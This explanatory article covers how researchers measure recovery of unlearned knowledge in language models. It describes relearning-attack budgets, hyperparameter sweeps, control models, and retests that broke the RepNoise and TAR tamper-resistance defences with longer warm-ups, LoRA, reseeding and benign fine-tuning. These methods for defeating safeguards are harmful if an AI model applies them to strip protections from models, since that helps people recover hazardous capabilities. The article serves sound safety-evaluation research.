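# Measuring how much unlearned knowledge can be recovered: attack budgets, hyperparameter sweeps and relearning curves

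## What a recovery experiment measures and what it must specify

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the model's other abilities. Developers may want to remove private data that someone has asked them to delete, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help a person build a weapon. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no index shows which weights hold a given fact. A clean solution would be to delete the material from the training data and retrain from scratch, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, judge this impractical at the size of pretraining datasets. Unlearning methods therefore alter the trained model, using a forget set, which contains the data or facts to remove, and a retain set, which represents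 what the model should keep.

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model, which means training it a little further, to bring back the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. A recovery experiment runs this attack as a test of how much knowledge comes back, with a stated budget, a stated score and a comparison model. The threat is practical for open-weight models, since anyone can download their weights and train them further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best unlearning methods. They add that in tests by researchers other than a method's developers, the best tamper resistance (how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights) is several hundred steps. Developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of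 thousands of training examples. Part of that gap comes from how each group set up its attack.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores about 25%. Correct answers are a proxy for dangerous abilities that the benchmark does not test directly. An unlearned model that scores near 25% may still have the knowledge, because the score measures only the model's outputs, which are easy to change.

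*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) shows how easily an image classifier can be made to fail on a class. One method it tests, labelled "Hiding", deletes the row of last-layer weights that produces the score for the unwanted class and leaves every earlier layer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the treated network got 100% of the forgotten class wrong, the same as a network trained from scratch without that class. A high error rate is also not always the right target. When the task was to forget 100 images of a class and keep the rest, the network treated with Hiding got all 100 wrong, but a network trained without those images still got about 80% of them right, because it had learned the class from the others.

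Deeb and Roger define removal without reference to a model's outputs. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and we train and then unlearn a model in each. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights differ between the worlds only through the randomness of training, and a person who holds the weights cannot tell which world they come from. Removal is complete if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, here from 0 bits to 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely. The definition fits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, so the example uses two neighbouring years.

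Nobody can compute that quantity for a real language model, so researchers test for it indirectly by fine-tuning. If the knowledge is still in the weights and unlearning has only suppressed it, a short training run can undo the suppression, and the model will then give answers that the run never taught it. If the knowledge is gone, the model can learn only what the new data contain. Weaker tests can miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Simple classifiers trained on those activations fail to find the knowledge, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard, still bring it out. Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning shows that it was still in the model, but failing to recover it may show only that the attack was weak. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own attack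 might fail against a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the model.

### One experiment from start to finish

A small experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has all the parts of a recovery experiment. It uses TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors.

The original model is Phi-1.5, a small language model that can answer the questions. The researchers unlearn 200 pairs about ten of the authors by gradient ascent, in which each update makes the model worse at the forget set. Before any attack, they need to score both models on the test questions, because there is nothing to recover unless the original model does well and the unlearned model does badly.

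For each author, the researchers pick one book, put every pair that mentions it into the test set, and draw the attack data only from the remaining pairs. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the attack data and score it by whether its answer contains the withheld title. They then compare the original, unlearned and relearned models on the same questions. Asked to complete a list of one author's books, the original model gives "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model gives "Tensor Law", and the relearned model gives "Le Petit Sultan" again. The attack data never contained that title, so the unlearned model's weights must still have contained it.

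If the attack data contains the knowledge being tested, a successful attack is weak evidence that the model still had that knowledge after unlearning. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier evaluation by Lynch and colleagues, who retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked questions that those books answer. Deeb and Roger instead score the attack on held-out facts, which the attacker never trains on.

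### The settings the attacker chooses

The attack budget limits how many steps, examples or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) an attacker can use, how many configurations they can try, and how much computing power they have. The attacker has many choices within those limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, list seven for each attack they ran on one tamper-resistant model: the dataset, the learning rate, the learning rate schedule, the optimizer, the number of steps, the batch size, and whether the attack updates all the weights or only a few added ones.

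Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program runs a small group of examples, the batch, through the model. It computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the error changes, and then adjusts the weights once. A full pass over the attack data is an epoch. Hence

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size.

A run on 64 examples with a batch size of 8 and 2 epochs takes 64 × 2 ÷ 8 = 16 steps. A step count alone is a poor measure of how much data the attacker used. Two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues list run for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate and differ only in batch size, so the one with a batch size of 32 processes 32,000 examples and the one with a batch size of 64 processes 64,000. Batch size also affects the claims that Casper and colleagues compare. A single pass over 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps at a batch size of 8 and about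 156 at a batch size of 64, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe attacks of similar length. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing units, and note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. In the simplest rule,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

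If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes before the budget runs out, and a tester can mistake this for resistance. If it is too high, training destroys the model's general ability along with the recovered knowledge. The effect of a given rate also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight adjustments. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so weights with small gradients still move. Lion uses only the sign of its running average, so apart from a small shrinkage term, it moves each weight by exactly the learning rate at every step. Deeb and Roger tried six rates between 1×10⁻⁷ and 3.2×10⁻⁶ with Lion, while the attacks in the list by Qi and colleagues all use 2×10⁻⁵ with AdamW. Because the optimizers differ, the lower rates do not make the Lion attack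 weaker.

The learning rate can change during a run. Warm-up raises it from near zero to its full value over the opening steps, when the optimizer's running averages come from only a few batches and a large update could destabilize the model. Decay then lowers it, often along half a cosine wave. Qi and colleagues designed an attack with 100 steps of warm-up and cosine decay over the remaining 900. Its rate is 1×10⁻⁵ at step 50, reaches the full 2×10⁻⁵ at step 100, is back at 1×10⁻⁵ by step 550 and ends near zero. The sum of its rates over all steps is half that of an equally long attack held at the peak rate. Two runs with the same number of steps and the same peak rate can therefore contain quite different amounts of training.

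Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank, r. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the attack begins from the unlearned model. LoRA needs much less memory, which makes it the natural choice for an attacker with modest hardware, and Hu and colleagues used it for all their relearning runs. It also limits the change to each matrix to rank r, so it explores a smaller set of possible changes than full fine-tuning. Unlearning that resists one kind of training may not resist the other. Deeb and Roger note that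 the developers of TAR, a tamper-resistance method, themselves showed it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.

Results also depend on chance. The seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of A. The published code for RepNoise, another defence that Qi and colleagues retested, did not shuffle the examples, so every run came out the same. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, repeated each attack with five seeds, and reported the lowest and highest results along with the average. An attacker can try again after an unlucky run, so the most successful run matters more to a defender than the typical one.

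The same reasoning justifies a hyperparameter sweep, in which the tester runs one attack under many settings and reports the strongest result. Deeb and Roger record the score after each of six epochs at each of six learning rates and keep the best. These 36 chances belong in the budget as much as the steps do. Because the scores are noisy, the best of the 36 will also be somewhat higher than the true value. Their test sets hold 157 questions, and they estimate that the sampling error of an average over two runs is up to about 5.5 percentage points either way.

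### Relearning time and the control model

Researchers first timed how fast forgotten material returns in image classifiers. Golatkar and colleagues defined re-learn time as the number of epochs a treated network needs, when trained on the forgotten images, before its loss (the error that training minimises) falls to a fixed threshold. Networks treated by reversed training or random labels seemed from their error rates to have forgotten the images, but relearned them very quickly. Their own method, which adds noise to the weights, slowed relearning to a rate closer to that of a network that had never seen the images. Deeb and Roger count *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021), which covers forgetting whole classes of data, among the later users of the measure. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) then tested against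 a more capable attacker, who searches for the best way to fine-tune. They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to resist learning to identify gender from professional biographies. The attacker had 50 trials to vary the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze, and they repeated the search six times with new seeds and data. The protected model did no better at the task than a randomly initialised one. Methods with the same aim for larger language models have held up less well when other researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues include them among the methods whose tested resistance ends at several hundred steps.

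Both groups compared the treated model with one that had never had the knowledge. This control is necessary because fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already had. While preparing their data, Henderson and colleagues found that a randomly initialised network could learn to identify gender from the original biographies with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, presumably by reading the pronouns. A protected model that did the same would have looked like a failed defence, even though the task was just easy. The researchers therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" so that prior knowledge could make a difference.

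Deeb and Roger object that a relearning time has no reliable baseline without a control. Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy on a set of questions from 26% to 60% in 200 steps. If the same attack brings a control model that never learned the material to 58%, the attack has mostly taught new material. If the control stays at 27%, the knowledge was already in the unlearned model's weights. Deeb and Roger ran such a check with invented birthdays, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They attacked a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking the best of many noisy scores would explain some of that excess.

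A randomly initialised network is a lenient control for a language model, because it must learn language before it can learn any biology, so almost any unlearned model will relearn faster. A stricter control has the same size and general training, but developers filtered the forget set's subject out of its training corpus. Testers also need an upper reference point. Fine-tuning on four-choice questions can raise the original model's score too, so Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's score after the attack by the original model's score after the same attack.

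### Three quantities that people call recovery

Even with every setting fixed, an experiment can report different things. One is recovery at a fixed budget. Henderson and colleagues write it as a gain over the control:

gain(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ)).

Here Dₙ is a set of n examples, f a fine-tuning procedure, θ the model under attack, θʳ the randomly initialised control and M the score. Each maximum runs over all the procedures the attacker may try, so the sweep is part of the definition. A gain of zero or less means that the attacker does no better starting from θ than from scratch.

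An experiment can measure recovery at a fixed budget or the budget needed for a fixed recovery. Golatkar's re-learn time is of the second type, measured in epochs. Henderson and colleagues define a version as the compute an attacker needs to bring the control to performance p, minus the compute needed to bring the attacked model there, but they leave measuring it to later work. They think the two measures suit different attackers. An attacker with little data cares how good the model can get with that data. An attacker with plenty of data can eventually teach the task even to the control, so a head start can only reduce the compute needed.

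The remaining quantity is an average over budgets. Henderson and colleagues average the gain over dataset sizes. Others plot the score against steps to get a relearning curve and take the area under it.

These quantities can rank two models' resistance differently. Suppose two models both start at 25%. The first climbs steadily to 45% by step 100 and stays there. The second stays at 25% until step 300, then climbs to 65% by step 400 and remains there.

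| Measurement | Early riser | Late riser |
|---|---|---|
| Score at step 200 | 45% | 25% |
| Score at step 500 | 45% | 65% |
| Steps needed to reach 40% | 75 | 338 |
| Steps needed to reach 60% | never | 388 |
| Average score over 500 steps | 43% | 37% |
| Average score over 1,000 steps | 44% | 51% |

The model whose relearning curve rises late looks safer when its score is averaged over 500 steps but more dangerous when judged by its score at step 500, though both figures come from the same run. If the budget is extended to 1,000 steps, the average also makes it look more dangerous.

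A measured relearning curve can also fall. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rate dropped for every unlearned model once relearning went beyond 40 steps. A score taken only at the end of a longer run would therefore have understated what the attacker had recovered earlier.

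## Two tamper-resistant models, retested with more seeds and a longer warm-up

In 2024 two research groups released language models trained to resist relearning attacks, and each published the attacks its model had withstood. RepNoise (Representation Noising) is meant to stop an attacker from fine-tuning a chat model into answering harmful questions. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is meant to keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge. In December 2024 Qi and colleagues reran the published attacks on the released weights. They broke both defences with small changes to the attacks, and in several cases by running the same attack again.

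### What the developers claimed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with about seven billion weights. They retrained it to minimise a sum of three terms:

loss = L(retain) − α × L(forget) + β × L(noise).

The first two terms are the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless and on harmful text. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the error on harmless text and raises it on harmful text. L(noise) measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set how much each term counts. The developers say this removes information about harmful content, so that fine-tuning cannot easily bring it back.

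Rosati and colleagues attacked the model with 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers, at learning rates of 3×10⁻⁵, 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵. One pass over 10,000 examples at their batch size of 4 takes 2,500 steps. After that attack, the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful test questions. They acknowledged that higher learning rates could break the defence.

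Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and enough compute for 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They excluded attackers who could pay for a large fraction of the original training, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. TAR scored 24.0% before any attack and averaged 31.3% after 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. Under the same attacks, the score for RMU, the activation-scrambling method, rose from 31.2% to 57.7%. TAR's average after attack was 27.6% on chemical security and 29.5% on cybersecurity, where the undefended model scored only 47.8% and 46.4%.

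The protection lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam, from 67.3% to 54.9% on subjects unrelated to biosecurity. With RMU, accuracy was 65.8%.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR's training has two stages. The first applies an ordinary unlearning method called Random Mapping, which assigns each token of hazardous text a fixed random vector and pushes the model's activations towards it. This stage alone brought biosecurity accuracy down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6%. TAR's resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to come from the second stage, in which the developers repeatedly attack the model and adjust it so that the attack fails.

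Each round starts with a simulated attack. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps. At several points along the way it measures how well the attack is going, using a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attacker is failing. It then computes the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights and uses it to adjust the weights from before the attack. The same adjustment includes a gradient that preserves normal behaviour on the retain set:

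new θ = θ − η × (λ₁ × g(tamper) + λ₂ × g(retain)).

θ is the model's weights before the attack, η is the learning rate, g(tamper) and g(retain) are the two gradients, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative weight. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights, so it can use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the starting weights. Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how each starting weight affects the result through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much memory for a model with billions of weights. The developers also save time by treating many points along a single simulated attack as separate attacks of different lengths.

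The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. The developers first tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, but the error exploded in the first few steps of the attack and was low in the later ones, so the attacker quickly recovered. They then switched to maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that gives all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability has an entropy of ln(128,256), or about 11.76, and can predict nothing. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

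The developers also added a 64-step attack combining retain-set and forget-set training to the simulations, because attacks of that kind had broken earlier versions. Average accuracy after the two corresponding test attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The developers present this as evidence that it is possible to patch specific weaknesses. However, a kind of attack missing from the simulations could still succeed, and the developers' own test attacks had influenced the design of the model they were testing.

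### The attack table

The original version of the paper lists 28 test attacks for biosecurity, and the current version lists 26. The developers removed two attacks of 5,000 steps when they shortened all the others from 1,000 steps to 500. Both versions list 24 for chemical security and cybersecurity. The table below gives the biosecurity attacks, with the number that use each setting in brackets.

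| Setting | Original version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 (26), 5,000 (2) | 500 (26) |
| Optimizer | AdamW (22), Adadelta (2), Schedule-Free AdamW (2), SGD with Nesterov momentum (2) | AdamW (20), the same three others (2 each) |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ (13), 4×10⁻⁵ (13), 2×10⁻⁶ (2) | 2×10⁻⁵ (12), 4×10⁻⁵ (12), 2×10⁻⁶ (2) |
| Schedule | Constant (23), 30-step warm-up (3), repeated decay and restart (2) | Constant (21), 30-step warm-up (3), repeated decay and restart (2) |
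| Batch size | 64 (24), 32 (2), 128 (2) | 64 (22), 32 (2), 128 (2) |
| Attack data | Forget set (20), other hazardous text (4), retain set (2), forget set then retain set (2) | Forget set (20), other hazardous text (2), retain set (2), forget set then retain set (2) |
| Weights trained | All (26), LoRA (2) | All (24), LoRA (2) |

Most of these attacks differ from a standard one in only one or two settings. Excluding the number of steps, the listed values allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 864 combinations, and the developers tried 26 of them, about 3%. No attack pairs LoRA with a warm-up, for example, and none has a warm-up longer than 30 steps.

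Tamirisa and colleagues reported that both LoRA attacks defeated TAR. They expected that later work could easily fix this, since they had already patched the model against attacks that mix retain-set and forget-set data. They also found that TAR was vulnerable to learning rates that the simulated attacks had not used. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than their abstract, which says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

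### The same attacks, five times each

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the developers' released weights, code, data, attack settings and scoring classifier, and changed only one setting, turning on shuffling. With shuffling off, they reproduced the published results. With it on, the published scores fell inside the range of their five runs. At learning rates of 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, both of which the developers had also tested, the most successful of the five runs made RepNoise almost as harmful as the same attack made the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

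Qi and colleagues then ran three of TAR's original attacks five times each. Every attack trained on the forget set for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. One used a batch size of 32, another a batch size of 64, and the third a batch size of 64 with a 30-step warm-up. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the attack with a batch size of 64 and no warm-up raised the score on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 45%, and that the other two failed completely. These published figures again fell within the range of Qi and colleagues' results, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, up from about 25% before the attack. The undefended model scored about 71%.

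Measurement noise cannot explain a rise of that size, because WMDP has 1,273 biosecurity questions and a model that guesses at random scores 25% with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The difference between the runs came from training.

After Qi and colleagues pointed out the variation, Tamirisa and colleagues looked for its cause and found a fault in how their test attacks shuffled the data. The Hugging Face data-loading code they used had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. They had therefore unknowingly tested TAR only on data orders that had already come up in the simulated attacks during its training.

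With the fault corrected, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps in every run and then varied between runs. They therefore shortened the attacks in their table to 500 steps, and they now report the average of three seeds for each. In the current version, TAR's average biosecurity accuracy after attack is 35.2%, up from 31.3% in the original.

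### A standard trainer and a gentler start

Both groups of developers wrote their own training code for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard Hugging Face trainer that many people have used and debugged over several years. The repeated attacks broke RepNoise more often and more consistently, and left the model about as vulnerable as the undefended one. On TAR, they were generally steadier and more successful.

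One likely reason for the difference on RepNoise is that the original code computed the loss incorrectly. Training code pads short examples so that every example in a batch has the same length, and the loss calculation should ignore this padding. The RepNoise attack trained on the padding as well as on the questions and answers, so part of each update had nothing to do with harmful answers. Qi and colleagues trained only on the answers.

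Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data that the developers had used both to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap can distort the result in either direction. Training the defence on most of the test questions could make it look stronger, but the attack trained on them too, which makes its success harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues kept the same data in their main comparison so that they could compare their results with the published ones.

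They then took an attack that had failed in TAR's original table, replaced its 30-step warm-up and constant learning rate with a 100-step warm-up and cosine decay, and changed nothing else. With the developers' code, the original attack's results varied widely from run to run, and it sometimes failed. The modified attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, and did even better with the standard trainer. Both versions take about 8.8×10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, so the longer warm-up requires no extra compute.

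Qi and colleagues found a likely explanation in the attacker's training error. Under two of TAR's original attacks, the error jumped during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect the resulting updates damaged the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair. With the longer warm-up, the jump mostly disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero.

A large gradient means that the error changes steeply around the released weights, so even an ordinary-sized step can raise it a lot. Since AdamW largely cancels out the gradient's size, the learning rate sets how far each weight moves on the first step, and a long warm-up keeps that rate low. Summed over the first 30 steps, the learning rate with a 30-step warm-up is about half that of a constant schedule, and with a 100-step warm-up it is about 15%. The modified attack also changed the later part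 of the schedule, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the warm-up. But the error jumped in the opening steps, long before the cosine decay began, so the warm-up is the more likely cause of the improvement.

Consistent with this explanation, Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when TAR's hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, its accuracy on the retain set was low too, whereas many of the other methods kept their general ability. We would expect this if the attack had wrecked the whole model. The developers considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. However, an attacker can see the error jump within a few steps, stop the run and start again with gentler settings. The current version of the attack table still has no warm-up longer than 30 steps, so the developers' correction deals with the seeds but leaves this weakness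 untested.

Qi and colleagues also repeated one of the two LoRA attacks and confirmed that it defeats TAR.

### Recovery from data without the knowledge

The attacks above train on the forget set, which has 6,046 examples in the version Qi and colleagues used. At 64 examples per step, a 1,000-step run passes over the set more than ten times, so a score above 60% may partly reflect biology the model learned from the attack.

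To test this, Qi and colleagues ran the modified attack on the retain set instead. It contains 42,426 examples chosen to represent what the model should keep, so each one appears about one and a half times during the run. If TAR had removed the hazardous knowledge, this training should not have brought it back. But accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered, with both the developers' code and the standard trainer.

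They found the same with RepNoise. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs, either written in the voice of an obedient assistant or taken from a public collection of ordinary instructions. Each run made 25 passes at a batch size of 64, or at most 50 steps. The model largely went back to answering harmful questions, though neither set contained any. This is more about refusal than knowledge, since a model can retain information that it doesn't output. The result still contradicts the developers' description of the method as removing harmful information.

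Tamirisa and colleagues had fine-tuned TAR on economics text in their own test. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They concluded that people could adapt the model to harmless uses without undoing the safeguard. But they used different data from the retain-set attack by Qi and colleagues, and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶, a tenth of that attack's peak rate. Both results can be correct, because TAR may withstand gentle training on economics and still lose its protection under stronger training on the retain set.

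The retain-set attack has no control model, so the argument depends on the retain set containing no hazardous biology. That assumption is reasonable, but the TAR developers found a good deal of forget-set material in another dataset, the general instruction data they had used to preserve normal behaviour.

### Checking the score before the attack

That contaminated data had affected TAR's first release, which Qi and colleagues call TAR v1. WMDP testers usually give the model a bare question and check which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. TAR v1 scored 24.0% this way, about the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template, which separates the user's message from the model's reply. The model now often wrote a full answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had either people or GPT-4o extract the choice from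 each response. TAR v1 scored above 45% by either method, before any fine-tuning.

Just adding the marker that normally opens a text raised TAR v1's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, even with the usual scoring and no chat template. The developers removed the contaminated examples and retrained the model. The new release, TAR v2, scored between 24.3% and 28.1% with every combination of template and opening marker. A tester who relied on TAR v1's bare-question score would have taken about 25% as its starting point and credited a later attack with recovering knowledge that anyone could already get through an ordinary chat window.

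A low starting score can also come from general damage to the model. The TAR developers tracked general ability mainly with MMLU, which, like WMDP, only requires the model to choose a letter. Qi and colleagues added tests in which the model must write out its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4% for the undefended model to 4.8% for TAR v2. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, it fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so MMLU missed most of the damage. Qi and colleagues scored the model with and without the opening marker and reported the better result. With the marker, TAR v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K.

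They traced the failures to nonsensical output, which also appeared in response to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" They measured how improbable each model's answers were under GPT-2, a small older language model, with higher scores indicating less fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, TAR v1 5.0 and TAR v2 16.4. Retraining on clean data had closed the gap that the chat template exposed, but it had made the model worse at ordinary biology. TAR v2 also refused less often, complying with 18.8% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 4.3% for the undefended model.

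These results complicate the comparison with other unlearning methods. A model that can barely write after unlearning will score near chance on hazardous questions whether or not the method removed any hazardous knowledge. Researchers running recovery experiments therefore need to report general ability before and after the attack, including at least one test that requires written answers.

### Should a tester report the mean or the maximum?

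Suppose that each run of an attack succeeds with probability p, and that the runs are independent. All n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one run of an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and may report that the defence holds. An attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

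| Chance that one run succeeds | At least one success in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | more than 99% |

The formula also shows that a few failures are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing five times in a row. To rule out a 5% success rate with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row.

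Under this attack, the defence either holds or collapses in each run, and averaging across runs hides this. If 30% of runs recover 65% accuracy and the rest stay at 25%, the mean is 37%, which looks like partial protection even though no run ends near 37%. An attacker can repeat the run until the defence collapses.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* provides a real example. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a rival defence called BECON, using a score that rises with the harmfulness of the model's answers after an attack. The main results, from a single seed, had RepNoise ahead at two of the attack settings. Reruns with two more seeds gave these scores for the attack with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵:

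| Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 46.21 |
| BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 34.33 |

RepNoise still has a slightly better mean score than BECON, but its highest score, which is what a persistent attacker would get, is clearly worse. The original seed was the only one of the three in which RepNoise did better than BECON. The same was true in the other setting, an attack lasting 20 epochs, where RepNoise scored 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 while BECON stayed between 24.57 and 27.47.

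Averaging over attacks is harder to defend than averaging over seeds, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. TAR's headline figure was a mean over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were variations of the same fine-tuning run on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA. If the two LoRA attacks raised the model's score to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 28%, even though anyone who used LoRA would recover nearly all the knowledge. Adding more failed attacks would lower the mean further without making the model any safer.

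Reporting the maximum has drawbacks too. The maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so the best of 50 runs on one model is not comparable with the best of five on another. Reporting it also assumes that attackers can tell which of their runs worked. A tester has WMDP's answer key, but a person trying to learn something dangerous may not know which version of the model is giving correct answers. They would still notice a run that produced nonsense, which is how attacks on TAR usually failed.

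The maximum is the better headline figure for a claim that attackers cannot recover the knowledge, provided the tester also reports the number of runs and the share that succeeded. Readers can then put that share into the formula to estimate what an attacker who makes more or fewer runs would achieve. Qi and colleagues likewise recommend repeating attacks with different seeds and reporting the worst result for the defence. The mean is suited to the risk that an ordinary user will remove the safeguard by accident while fine-tuning the model for harmless reasons, because such a user usually trains once and does not search for the most damaging run.

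### The value of a limited defence

TAR did make recovery less reliable under some of the original attacks, so neither retest shows that the defences are worthless. If each run succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so a success rate of 30% multiplies the expected cost by about 3.3. The added expense is small when a run costs tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues estimate even for attacks of thousands of steps, but it could matter more for a much larger model. With the longer warm-up, the attack succeeds consistently, which removes most of this expense.

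Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance with the ratings testing laboratories give safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, so a buyer can arrange for guards to arrive within 15 minutes. TAR might similarly be rated as resistant to 500 steps of full fine-tuning at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, with a warm-up of at most 30 steps and without LoRA. The developers' current results come close to supporting that rating, although an average over three seeds does not rule out occasional successful attacks.

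The comparison with a safe's 15-minute rating fails because a burglar has limited time with one safe and may be caught, while someone who has downloaded a model can copy the weights, attack them in private, and start again from a fresh copy after every failure. The attacker can also use tools that the rating doesn't cover.

The developers describe tamper resistance as one measure among several. Tamirisa and colleagues write that it raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Qi and colleagues agree that a safeguard may be worth having even if it only prevents accidental removal, as long as its developers disclose that limit.

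Later tests also found some benefit from TAR. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines whether models refuse harmful requests after two kinds of attack that need no long training run. One removes the part of a model's activations associated with refusal, and the other supplies the opening words of the answer. TAR complied with 9% to 62% of requests, depending on the attack and test set. The attacks raised its compliance several times over in some cases, but it remained substantially more resistant than both the undefended model and SEAM, another defence against harmful fine-tuning.

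## Testing recovery on facts the attacker never sees

Qi and colleagues attacked TAR with the retain set to avoid teaching it the hazardous material again, but this works only if the retain set contains none of that material. Deeb and Roger had already published another solution in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They split the forget set into two parts, let the attacker train on one, and score the model only on the other. If the facts in the two parts are independent, training on the first cannot teach the model the answers to the second.

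### Splitting the forget set

The tester divides the facts at random into T, which the attacker receives, and V, which is held out. The developer unlearns both parts. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

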